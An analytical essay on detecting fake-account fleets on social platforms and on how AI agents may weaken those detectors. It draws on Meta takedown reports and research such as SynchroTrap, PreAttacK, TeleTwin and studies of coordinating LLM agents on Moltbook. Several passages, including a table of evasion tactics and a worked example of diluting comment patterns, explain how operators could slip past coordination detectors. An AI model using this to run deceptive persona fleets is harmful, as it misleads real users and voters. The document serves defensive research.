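Both systems rest on the assumption that befriending real people takes operators too much work. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for fake accounts made so cheaply that they are "unable to befriend many real users". Xu and colleagues similarly argue that camouflaging fake accounts among genuine ones is too difficult at scale. This was mostly true before AI agents, because a person had to hold every conversation. An agent can talk with a hundred people at once and remember what each of them said last week.

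Real people still have to accept the agent's requests, so a platform can also measure whose requests they accept. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that examines whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond, because they respond differently to fakes than to real users. After a few requests, SybilEdge could rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine user more than 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues also point out that an operator who sends many requests will collect many rejections, which are easy to detect. But an agent that gets to know people in a group before sending them requests may receive fewer rejections than a stranger with an attractive photograph.

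A platform can also account for people who accept almost any friend request. *Integro* describes a detector that predicts from users' behaviour who is likely to befriend a fake, and gives those users' friendships less weight before it spreads trust as SybilRank does. In a deployment at Tuenti, the detector was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank (Boshmaf, 2016). This should work while a fleet's friends are mainly careless people. If agents can also win over careful people, a platform can no longer tell which friendships to give less weight.

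All of these tests took place before AI agents could maintain friendships for months, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to agent-run fleets. The campaigns of 2026 don't show that such agents have become good at making friends, either. Linvill found no engagement with the data-centre accounts, and IntelEye's co-founder said his company's agents had little success. The friendship assumption is weaker than it was, but these cases don't show that a large fleet has violated it.

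The assumption never applied equally to every platform. SybilRank needs friendships that both people have accepted, as on Facebook. On X or Instagram, a persona can follow thousands of real people without their approval, so following someone is almost no evidence of trust. A real person following the persona is stronger evidence, but people follow accounts for jokes and news without knowing or caring who runs them.

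### Large careless networks and small careful ones

The best recent evidence about shared equipment comes from Meta's August 2026 report, which describes both very careless and very careful operators. One fraud network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. It used AI-generated images of celebrities and religious or political scenes to attract Facebook users, mostly in the United States, then told those who responded that they had won a prize and had to pay a fee to release it. The network claimed its accounts were in many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate number of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

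The operators also put coded strings in their posts, which Meta believes they used to track the campaign, much as advertisers do. The strings were another rare detail the accounts shared. An operator who could track 35 accounts by hand would need labels to track half a million.

Three Iranian influence networks in the same report were far smaller and more careful. The table also includes a network that Meta attributes to a terrorist group operating on the Pakistan-Afghanistan border. Meta counts accounts, Pages and groups together as "assets".

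| Network | Assets removed | Equipment and connections |
|---|---|---|
| Gift-card fraud, run mainly from Nigeria | More than 500,000 | A few devices, each with a very large number of accounts |
| Terrorist group in Pakistan and Afghanistan | About 1,600 | Accounts on many different devices |
| Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan | 118 | Separate devices and operators for each media brand; hidden origin |
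| Iranian network aimed at African countries | 48 | Devices chosen to avoid overlaps; hidden origin |
| Iranian network aimed at the United States | 35 | Connections that appeared to be American or Canadian |

Meta caught the careful networks too, so using separate devices does not make a fleet undetectable. Meta says its investigations found links to people in Iran, but does not say what those links were. In the Azerbaijani case, Meta describes the separation as between brands, so accounts promoting the same brand may still have shared a device. The terrorist group was also caught despite using many devices, but it was spreading propaganda and trying to recruit fighters, which gave Meta other ways to find it. None of these cases shows that linking accounts by device would have been enough on its own.

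The cases also do not prove that large fleets generally share more than small ones, since Meta describes only networks it caught, and automated systems may remove a small, careless one without it ever appearing in a report. The pattern does, however, fit the cost of keeping accounts separate. If a second-hand phone costs $50, giving every account its own phone would cost about $1,750 for the 35 Iranian assets aimed at the United States and $25 million for the gift-card network. Software that imitates a phone would be cheaper, provided the platform does not recognise it. Most fraudsters would not spend millions to protect accounts that earn very little each, whereas a government can easily spend a few thousand dollars on a propaganda campaign.

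AI agents remove only part of the difficulty of keeping accounts apart. The task takes discipline as well as equipment, because a tired employee who logs in to an account on the wrong phone can permanently connect two personas. Well-designed software should make this mistake less often, but it still needs devices and connections that the platform accepts, and it can repeat a configuration error across a thousand accounts before anybody notices.

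A fleet of about 1,000 accounts, like IntelEye's, falls between the extremes. At the same assumed price, a separate phone for each account would cost $50,000 in total. A government or a well-paid contractor could afford that, but a small firm might prefer to save the money. If the accounts are bought, those from one seller may share a phone-number supplier or a registration device even after they go to different customers. Linking accounts by these shared details could then reveal the seller's whole stock, which would help a platform remove it. But a platform that treated the group as one fleet would misjudge its size and who was behind it.

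Linking accounts by shared devices, numbers and connections should therefore work well against large, cheap fleets and poorly against small ones whose operators can pay for separate ones for each persona. The small fleets may be just as important. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the 31 Instagram accounts in the Iranian network aimed at the United States. A platform could remove nearly every fake account by linking devices and still miss some of the few that people read.

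## Whether an account's history gives it away

An operator who gives every persona its own phone and connection can defeat linkage, but each account still has a history. Banks check that history for a lifecycle signature, such as Martin Hale's six-month-old credit file at age 40. That test would fail on a platform because genuine 40-year-olds open their first Instagram account every day, so a platform has to judge what an account has done since it registered.

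Even so, a persona's life resembles that of a synthetic identity closely enough to compare them stage by stage.

| Stage | Synthetic identity | Fake persona | What a platform can observe | Genuine users who look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | A refused application opens a credit file | A script, an agent or a hired worker registers the account | Bursts of registrations with similar names and form-filling | A school class signing up together |
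| Ageing | The file gets older while the fraudster makes small payments | The account sits unused, often in a seller's stock | Months with few or no posts and friends | People who only read, or who forgot they signed up |
| Building a reputation | Piggybacking and punctual payments raise the credit score | The persona posts about harmless subjects and collects friends or followers | Bland posts, and friend requests to people whom fakes often approach | Newcomers, and small businesses looking for customers |
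| Activation | The bust-out | The persona starts promoting its operator's cause | A new name, subject or language, especially on several accounts at once | A renamed business, or people who take up politics before an election |
| Abandonment | The operator disappears and leaves a debt | The operator drops, deletes or sells the account | Sudden silence or deletion | People who lose interest or leave the platform |

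Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so no single sign would justify closing an account. The signs are much stronger evidence when many accounts show them together, and most of the successes below depended on comparing accounts.

### Accounts made for storage

In its August 2026 report, Meta describes an operation, based mostly in Pakistan, that used a script to create more than 575,000 Facebook accounts in bursts and then left them almost untouched. Meta disabled them all. It believes the makers were storing the accounts until they looked old and legitimate enough to use in scams. It suspects that one group made the accounts for others to use, though a single operator may have planned to both make and use them.

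The accounts had few or no posts and connections, so detectors that rely on behaviour had little to analyse. Meta found the accounts partly through registration details, which it does not specify, and partly through their names. A program had apparently assembled Hindi names without regard to how the language works. One name repeats a consonant three times and then another consonant three times, which Meta compares to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK".

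The makers could easily have avoided that mistake, since any current language model can list plausible Hindi names. The registration details may be harder to change, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what they were. Meta also gives no false-positive rate. A rule against impossible names could wrongly flag people who use a joke name or whose name comes from a language the rule's author did not consider.

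*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) explains why old accounts are worth storing. Platforms close new accounts on weak evidence but want much stronger evidence before closing older ones, to limit the harm to genuine users. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 fraudulent accounts from 27 merchants over ten months in 2012 and 2013. The merchants had typically kept an account for 31 days before selling it, and one had kept its stock for nearly a year.

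Thomas and colleagues left the accounts they had bought unused and checked how many Twitter suspended. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of those that stayed dormant. This is a rare direct measurement of recall, because the researchers knew that every account was fraudulent. But the measurement is old, and Twitter's detectors at the time mainly looked for spam, which dormant accounts do not send.

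More recent sellers offer accounts with an audience as well as age. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts on sale at 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. Sellers kept adding stock as older listings disappeared. More than 70% of the accounts whose profiles the researchers could see were less than three and a half years old. The most common category was humour and memes, so some of the accounts probably began as somebody's hobby. Sellers on dark-web markets also state whether an account is aged and whether it already has posts. An operator who buys accounts, as IntelEye did, can therefore skip up to three of the five stages.

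Selling an account can leave a trace in its history, because the new owner logs in from a different device and place and may write in a different language. Someone who emigrates and buys a new phone produces the same changes. A platform would have better evidence of sales if several hundred accounts changed this way in the same week.

### Catching accounts as they register

Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to build a detector that recognises fraudulent accounts by how they registered, before they have aged. They grouped each merchant's accounts by the structure of their names, since a merchant's software might build every username the same way, for example from the first name and a few random letters. They then added signs of automatic registration, such as the time between opening and submitting the sign-up form, which was a second or less for one merchant, and the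 steps a new user took immediately afterwards.

When run on all the accounts that had joined Twitter in the previous year, the detector matched several million. It also matched 95% of the accounts the researchers had bought, but they had built it from those same accounts, so its recall on unseen ones was probably lower. Hand checks of 4,800 matches put precision at 99.99%. After Twitter suspended the matching accounts, only 0.08% of them appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals to be fraudulent too. That leaves about six wrongful suspensions per 100,000 suspended accounts if every genuine user appealed, but someone who had forgotten about an unused account would not have done so.

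The suspensions disrupted the market only briefly. Thomas and colleagues immediately bought another 14,067 accounts and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. Two weeks later, they found that it had suspended only 54% of a further 6,879 accounts, so almost half worked. Twitter had not yet built the detector into its sign-up process, so the lower rate does not show that the merchants had learned to evade it. However, Thomas and colleagues warn that they did not design the detector for opponents who adapt.

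WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social network, later ran a registration detector every day. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (2019) describes the detector, which compares new accounts in pairs, connects those whose registrations look suspiciously similar, and flags the dense clusters. It flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team found that more than 96% of those were fake.

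The other 4% would be up to 16,000 genuine newcomers per million registrations. That would be a false-positive rate of about 2.6% if the system missed no fakes, and higher if it missed some. Precision is still high because so many registrations are fake. Among established accounts, of which perhaps 5% are fake, the same false-positive rate would limit precision to about 67%. Platforms can therefore be stricter at registration than later, also because a newcomer turned away by mistake has no friends or photographs on the platform to lose.

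Facebook, too, stops most fake accounts during registration. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company disabled 6.1 billion in a single year, the vast majority at that stage. Fakes still made up roughly 4% to 5% of active users for several years.

Some accounts escape detection because real people open them. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes customers who paid freelancers on a website for very small jobs to create accounts and hand over the passwords. One customer obtained 2,290 YouTube accounts for about $252. Different people had opened them, and the website let customers spread the work over time. Comparing registrations would reveal little about such a batch, although some customers made detection easier by demanding the same password for every account.

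### The first weeks of activity

Once an account starts making friends, the platform has more evidence, but by then it has failed to protect the people who accepted. Breuer and colleagues call this the "early detection paradox". Their method, PreAttacK, judges a new Facebook account by the people it asks to befriend, before anyone replies. Fakes tend to approach certain people and genuine newcomers tend to approach others. PreAttacK starts from the base rate and updates the odds that the account is fake after each request:

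new odds = old odds × (share of fakes' requests that go to this person ÷ share of genuine users' requests that go to this person)

If 5% of new accounts are fake, the odds that a new account is fake start at 1 to 19. Suppose the account sends requests to three people, and a fake account's request is four times as likely as a genuine user's to go to each of them. The odds rise to 64 to 19, a 77% chance. A fourth request, to someone whom a genuine user's request is four times as likely to go to, would lower the chance to 46%.

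PreAttacK treats the requests that an account receives in the same way. After an account had sent or received 20 requests in total, the method ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine account about 90% of the time. Among fakes that eventually befriended a real user, the median account had sent or received 29 requests by then, so the method can often flag a fake before that happens. It can do little about accounts like the Pakistani stock, which made few or no connections. It also depends on fakes pursuing the same people, and agents that get to know a group first may not do that.

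*On Detecting Growing-Up Behaviors of Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) classes more than 90% of malicious accounts on WeChat as "growing-up" accounts, which act like ordinary users while they make connections. WeChat users can see only their friends' posts, so a scammer needs to make friends first. The paper's detector, Muses, connects accounts to the internet addresses, app versions and kinds of action they have in common, then scores the resulting groups. In a test on about 440,000 accounts, it achieved 82% recall at 90% precision, with roughly twice the recall of three earlier methods.

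That is a good result for accounts that are trying to look normal. But the data covered only the first week after registration, so the result may not hold for a persona that behaves well for a year. WeChat's security team also supplied the labels, so any fakes the team had missed counted as genuine.

Meta's March 2026 report describes the early stages of an Iranian influence operation that had 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Pages, and mainly addressed Americans. The operators first built a small group of "creators", each with a detailed biography and several AI-generated photographs. One posed as an American political scientist and another as an Albanian cartoonist. A larger ring of simpler "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts. The creators mixed political content with general news. They also reposted content from prominent pro-Palestinian accounts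 and tagged those accounts, probably hoping to be reposted in turn.

Meta says it removed the operation before the personas had built a real audience. About 41,000 accounts followed the operation's Instagram accounts, but Meta found negligible engagement from real communities and does not say who the followers were. The operation was new to Meta's platforms, but dozens of its personas had been active on X since 2024. Meta identified it from technical traces and from behaviour that the accounts shared. One creator's history might not have been enough to identify it, because real political scientists also repost activists.

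After the removal, the operators quickly returned with much less elaborate accounts. Some commented on protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and did almost nothing. Meta thinks the operators were keeping the inactive ones for later.

### When operators activate their accounts

An operator must eventually use a stored account, which is the closest equivalent to a bust-out for a persona. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network used 6 Facebook accounts to run 4 Pages that posed as Hungarian and Ukrainian news outlets. The operators had created some of the Pages months earlier and posted legitimate news on them. Just before the campaign, they renamed the dormant Pages all at once, then used political advertisements to promote invented stories, mostly against the opposition party Tisza. About 15,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. Meta removed the network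 before the election.

One renamed Page is weak evidence, since shops and clubs often change their names. Several apparently unrelated Pages that change names at the same time are more suspicious, though a publisher rebranding its local newspapers would produce the same pattern. Meta does not say that the renaming led its investigators to the network, and with so few Pages they may have noticed it only afterwards. The renaming also comes late, so a detector that waits for it may have only days to act before voters see the campaign.

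Operators can avoid an abrupt change. Another network, run from France and Spain and probably working for Russian clients, advertised patriotic but non-political content to attract a genuine audience in France and several African countries. It then began adding political posts. Some of the profiles behind it appear to have come from account farms, yet about 184,200 accounts followed its 24 Pages. A real football fan who gradually becomes angry about politics might change subject in much the same way.

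Abandonment is even weaker evidence, because silence after an election fits both a finished campaign and a voter who is tired of politics. It can help an investigation if many accounts fall silent on the same day. Meta notes that scammers often close accounts and reuse the equipment for their next scheme, so an abandoned account may still be linked to its successors through that equipment.

### Why agents weaken dormancy as a sign

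Leaving an account dormant saves work. If a convincing persona takes ten minutes of reading and writing a day, a thousand personas take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At $5 an hour, that costs $25,000 a month. An AI agent might process 50,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) per persona each day. At a dollar per million tokens, the fleet would cost $1,500 a month. These prices are assumptions, and either operator would also pay for devices and connections, but agents would still cost less even if the prices were wrong by a large margin.

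If AI agents can easily keep fabricated accounts active, dormancy could become misleading as well as less useful. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are fabricated. If 300 of the fabricated accounts and 2,000 of the genuine ones are dormant, 13% of dormant accounts are fabricated, well above the 5% base rate. If agents then keep 270 of those 300 active, the share falls to 30 out of 2,030, or 1.5%. Dormancy would then be weak evidence that an account is genuine, and purging dormant accounts would mostly remove genuine users who read without posting or have forgotten their passwords.

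Activity also exposes the operator, because it produces friend requests, replies and posting times that detectors can analyse, whereas a dormant account gives them almost nothing. An agent cannot make an account older than it is, so an operator who wants a two-year history for an election must start two years ahead, or buy an older account and risk a break in its pattern of activity when the owner changes.

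There is little evidence so far that operators keep whole fleets convincingly active for months. An Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's August report used an AI provider's software to write comments that suited each post, but those accounts existed mostly to boost the network's main pages. The Iranian operators' return to thin, mostly inactive personas suggests that they still found building personas slow or expensive. Neither case is much evidence about agents that run entire accounts.

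### No bust-out to learn from

When Hale busts out, the bank has a record of the unpaid debt and the date of the bust-out. The loss stays on record even if the bank books it in the wrong category, so anyone looking for missed synthetic identities can start with the written-off accounts. Because the bank knows the date, it can also look at Hale's account as it stood six months earlier and train a model to recognise similar accounts before they default.

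A persona may never do anything so decisive. It might chat about gardening for two years and remark once a month that a certain candidate seems dishonest. None of the remarks breaks a rule, nobody loses money, and no user has an obvious reason to complain. If the platform misses this persona, it remains among millions of accounts presumed genuine, and the platform has nothing like a bank's list of bad debts to narrow the search. There is also no date when the persona's preparation ends and its use begins, so even after catching it, the platform would struggle to say which part of its history should have been a warning.

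Without a financial loss to mark an account as fake, researchers have to find substitutes. In their survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) criticise treating deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as genuine. Sophisticated fakes can survive for a long time, and real people close accounts for many reasons. Like banks' fraud labels, a platform's own suspensions leave out whatever the old detector missed.

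PreAttacK also depends on labels that show which existing users are fake. Breuer and colleagues report that Facebook uses other classifiers to label nearly all of its long-standing users. If those classifiers have labelled the gardening persona genuine, the persona's friend requests become examples of how genuine people behave.

Buying accounts, as Thomas and colleagues did, gives much more reliable labels, but only for the kind of account that merchants sell. A government that raises its own personas has no reason to sell them. To measure recall on long-lived personas directly, a platform could have its staff run a test fleet with AI agents and count how many of the accounts its detectors catch after a month, six months and a year. However, the fleet would have to deceive real users to be realistic, and its behaviour would reflect what the staff expect an attacker to do.

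## Whether coordinated behaviour shows when every post differs

An operator who gives each persona its own phone and a believable history still has to make the personas act together, for example by praising the same candidate or boosting the same posts. Detectors of coordinated behaviour look for the resulting similarities between accounts. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the assumption behind these detectors, which is that genuine users normally show some individuality in what they do online, so a group of accounts that shows none may be acting together. This assumption is less reliable against AI agents because they can make every post in a campaign different.

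### From shared actions to groups

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that many later detectors follow:

1. Choose a trace, which is a kind of action that coordinated accounts are likely to have in common. It might be the links they post, the posts they reshare, the times they are active or the people they reply to.
2. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge. In one test, the minimum was ten reshares.
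3. Describe each account by a vector, a list with one number for each link, reshared post or time slot. The number is higher if the account used the item often and if few other accounts did.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of vectors is.
5. Compare the similarities with what independent users would produce, and keep only the ties that stand out.
6. Collect the accounts that the remaining ties connect into groups.

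For the rarity of an item, the method can use the same weight as for shared devices, log10(N ÷ k), where k is now the number of accounts that posted a link. Suppose 1,000 accounts are active in a debate, and three of them posted these links:

| Link | Accounts that posted it | Weight | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news story | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obscure blog post | 10 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
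| Little-known petition | 10 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Football results | 100 | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |

A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts with the same pattern. It is calculated by multiplying the two accounts' numbers for each link, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For Ana and Ben, the cosine is (2 × 2 + 2 × 2) ÷ (2.84 × 3.00), or 0.94.

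| Pair | Similarity if all links count equally | Similarity with rarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The weights almost erase the tie between Ana and Cleo, who share only a news story that half the accounts posted.

Deciding whether 0.94 is suspicious is harder. In several of their tests, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of ties. This is practical, but it always keeps some ties, even on a platform with no fleets. They suggest a stricter test for future work: repeatedly shuffling the links among the accounts and counting how often Ana and Ben come out as similar as they really are. Even that test would need a very strict threshold on a large platform. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a similarity that arises by chance once in a million pairs would turn up about 50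 times.

Shuffling also doesn't account for people's interests. Ana and Ben may belong to the same gardening club, which published the blog post and started the petition. The test can show that two accounts do not act independently, but not that one person controls both.

Coordination does not imply automation either. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same images about the Hong Kong protests and found 315 in three groups, two against the protesters and one for them. They also ran bot-detection software on the accounts from three of their five case studies, and in two of the three it gave most of the coordinated accounts a human-like score.

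### SynchroTrap at Facebook

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a similar method that Facebook had already used on a much larger scale. SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they happen within a set time, such as an hour, and either have the same target or come from the same internet address. To measure how similar two accounts are, it divides their number of matches by their total number of actions, counting each matched pair as one action. If two accounts each like ten pages and eight of the likes match, their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

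In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged at least 99% of the accounts malicious, a category that included real users' hacked accounts. Roughly 1.5 million of the accounts had liked the same pages, followed the same Instagram users or installed the same apps at about the same times. SynchroTrap detected these accounts without relying on a shared internet address, though many may have had one. These figures measure precision and do not cover the malicious accounts that SynchroTrap missed.

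Cao and colleagues think attackers act at similar times for economic reasons. They rent machines by the hour, and their customers want a given number of likes by a deadline. AI agents reduce the labour but don't change the deadline, so an operator hired to influence an election still has to finish before election day.

Attackers can still spread their actions out. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without becoming too similar, but with a week divided into 168 one-hour windows, the limit is about 10^49 accounts, which is too high to be useful in practice. The real limit must be far lower, but it depends on thresholds that Facebook kept confidential.

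### What rewriting removes

Copied text is the easiest trace of coordination to remove. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to defeat detectors that look for it, and Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that operators would paraphrase their posts with a language model. Pacheco and colleagues instead looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, expecting paraphrasing to leave the hashtags unchanged, but current models can easily vary those too.

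Other traces of coordination are harder for an operator to avoid. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a public toolkit that searches for accounts posting identical or similar text, sharing the same links, resharing the same posts or replying to the same posts. The next table adds hashtags and timing, and lists what an operator would lose by avoiding each trace.

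| Trace | How an operator can avoid it | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or similar wording | Have a model rewrite every post | Almost nothing |
| The same hashtags | Vary or drop them | The chance to make a hashtag trend |
| The same posting times | Spread posts over hours or days | Speed, and the look of a sudden wave of opinion |
| The same links | Leave them out | Visitors to the operator's website |
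| Reshares of the same posts | Reshare less | The boost to those posts |
| Likes or comments on the same accounts | Boost them less | The boost to those accounts |

Likes and reshares, unlike posts, have no wording for a language model to change. If a fleet is meant to make a few accounts look popular, its members have to act on those accounts, and the platform records every such action. A fleet that only spreads an opinion has more freedom, since each persona can express it in a different conversation.

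The Israeli influence-for-hire network that wrote its comments with AI was used mainly to boost posts. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages. Some posed as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts commented on their posts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". A search for copied comments would probably have found little, but the automated accounts kept commenting on posts from the same accounts.

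Meta says it found the network while investigating suspected coordinated behaviour in the region, but does not say whether the repeated comments helped it do so. Those comments alone would not have been enough to identify the network, because a popular singer's real fans also comment on the same account every day. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, far more than Meta removed, so most of the followers were not among the removed accounts. They may have included real people as well as bought followers.

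Agents could also hide the pattern by commenting elsewhere. Suppose each child comments ten times a day on one mother and once each on 90 unrelated accounts that no other child comments on. If we ignore rarity weights, the similarity between two children falls from 1 to 0.53. With 900 unrelated accounts it falls to 0.10, but an account that posts 910 comments a day is suspicious anyway.

Operators do not always take the easy precaution of varying their posts. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its fake news sites, but one of its clusters still posted identical text from different accounts in quick succession. Meta took this as a sign that a script was doing the posting.

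### Agents that coordinate without being told how

Agents may also produce traces that whoever runs them never planned. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers gave the operators no guidance on how to coordinate, and varied only what they knew. In one version, each operator knew only the goal. In another, it also knew who its teammates were. In a third, the team periodically discussed its results and agreed on a strategy. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds.

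| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts' meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reshares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Even operators that did not know each other wrote similar posts and reshared the same material. Knowing who their teammates were affected several measures nearly as much as planning together did. One agent said it would reshare a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". In their discussions, the agents advised each other to use shared key phrases and amplify one another's posts, two of the patterns used to detect coordination.

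This is encouraging for detection, with some reservations. Nobody told the operators to avoid detection, and one extra sentence in their instructions might have changed their behaviour. All ten had the same goal, whereas the ordinary users came from two opposing camps, which must have made them look more varied. Comparing the operators with only the 20 sympathetic users would be a harder test. Orlando and colleagues measured how strongly the agents coordinated, but did not test how many of them a detector would catch or how many ordinary users it would wrongly flag.

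### A test with hidden campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) did test detectors, in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public Telegram channels, which are one-way feeds that subscribers read. About a fifth of the messages were on the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflict. The researchers then had a language model write campaigns about invented organisations and vague rumours, and added these to a copy of the real messages without publishing anything on Telegram. Because they had made the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were part of them, which is rarely possible on a real platform.

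Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel posted ten ordinary messages a day in the style of a real channel, plus either one or four messages promoting the campaign's claim. The channels copied the claim, paraphrased it, translated it into Russian or restated it in their own voice. They posted it within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a link. The researchers tried 20 combinations of these settings and generated each three times.

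Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the detector compares | Campaigns it handles well | Score | What weakens it | Score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 100% | Rewording | 36–53% |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 95–97% | Posting over six hours | 42–54% |
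| Links | Posts with a shared link | 100% | Leaving out the link | No better than guessing |
| Similar wording | Reworded claims about a named organisation | 86–93% | Vague claims with no names | 74–80% |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day, in any style | 100% | One vague post a day | 87–94% |

Three of the five detectors became useless after changes that any operator could make in an afternoon. The detector that compared meaning did much better. Its model places sentences with similar meanings close together, even in different languages, so an English post and its Russian translation still matched. It also adjusted for how much each channel posted. Without that adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaigns because news channels cover the same events.

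Even at the 94% in the last row, about 6% of the real channels, or 12 of the 195, outranked the average campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten places. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found only one from the campaign. When the campaign channels also restated the claim in their own voices, the top ten usually contained none of them.

To catch eight of the ten channels in that last campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, or about 32, so only about 20% of the channels it flagged would belong to the campaign. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect public reports about the war, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. By contrast, the detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Antonakaki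 and Ioannidis think the detectors tend to pick out communities whose members relay the same sources.

Some of those flags may be correct. The researchers counted every real channel as genuine, but nobody knows whether some of the channels that echo each other have one controller. The results may also overstate how well the detector finds campaign posts. The same model wrote all the ordinary posts in a campaign, in response to the same headlines, so the detector may partly have matched those. That can't fully explain the results, because detection got worse when campaign posts fell from four a day to one. Even one a day is far more frequent than the campaign posts of a persona that chats about gardening and criticises a candidate once a month.

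Another experiment placed campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where AI agents also played most of the genuine channels. Every detector failed, including the one that compared meaning, which scored about 60% on campaigns like those it had identified perfectly among real channels. This was partly because the campaign channels now posted more ordinary material, which diluted the signal. The main reason was that the simulated genuine channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, because the same model wrote for all of them. If more real people have AI write their posts, genuine channels on real platforms may also become more alike, though probably not by as much, since people use different models and have different things to say.

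In the simulation, some genuine channels also picked up the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words. The detector flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. If a fleet persuades real users, the detector could therefore mistake them for part of the fleet.

### Two counts of coordination on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in late January 2026, lets researchers observe AI agents outside the laboratory. Only agents can post there, though people set them up and often direct them. Two studies looked for agents with a common controller and got very different results.

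| | Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild* | Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days from 28 January | January to March |
| Agents | 27,270 | 174,458 |
| Flagged by at least one signal | 3,734 (13.7%) | 115,232 (66.1%) |
| Repeated text | Identical posts under different names | Nearly identical posts, including those by a single agent |
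| Timing | Two agents active in mostly the same ten-minute periods | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds |
| Other signals | Numbered versions of one name; replies to oneself | Three posts in a row less than a second apart; extremely high volume |

The difference comes largely from the definitions. Lu and colleagues flagged 98,504 agents for rapid posting and 80,960 for repeated text, with many agents in both groups. At least 33,800 were flagged for rapid posting alone. Posting three times in three seconds is good evidence that a program runs the account, but on Moltbook a program runs every account, and rapid posting is no evidence that the same person runs more than one. An agent that repeats itself also counts towards the 66.1%, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted repeated text only if it appeared under more than one name. The longer period also gave each agent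 more time to trigger a signal.

The smaller figure is also too broad, because it includes up to 1,183 agents whose only signal was replying to their own posts, which requires no second account. Without them, the share would be at least 9.4%.

The two studies agree much more closely on timing. Lu and colleagues found only 27 agents that posted in sync. Zhang and colleagues found 160 pairs with closely matching activity, which is at most 320 agents, or 1.2% of the total. Even these agents need not share a controller. Half of the posts that received a comment got their first within 16 seconds, so independent agents that check the site constantly could easily act at nearly the same time.

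Lu and colleagues inspected 200 flagged agents and judged 94% of them correctly flagged. They call the 66.1% share a lower bound because their method misses paraphrased posts. It may be a lower bound on agents that post mechanically, but it could be far too high as a count of agents that share a controller. Requiring two signals reduced the share to 37.0%, and requiring three left 32 agents. Even two signals do not establish a shared controller, because a single badly written program can both post rapidly and repeat itself.

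Some of the coordination on Moltbook was obvious. One group posted the same instruction for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. Another had 141 agents whose names differed only by a number. Their operators had little reason to hide, since Moltbook welcomes automated accounts. Facebook would close a persona's account for the same behaviour, so a detector's success on Moltbook is weak evidence that it would catch a fleet trying to pass as human. Moltbook also has no human posters, so researchers can't use it to measure how often the signals would flag real people.

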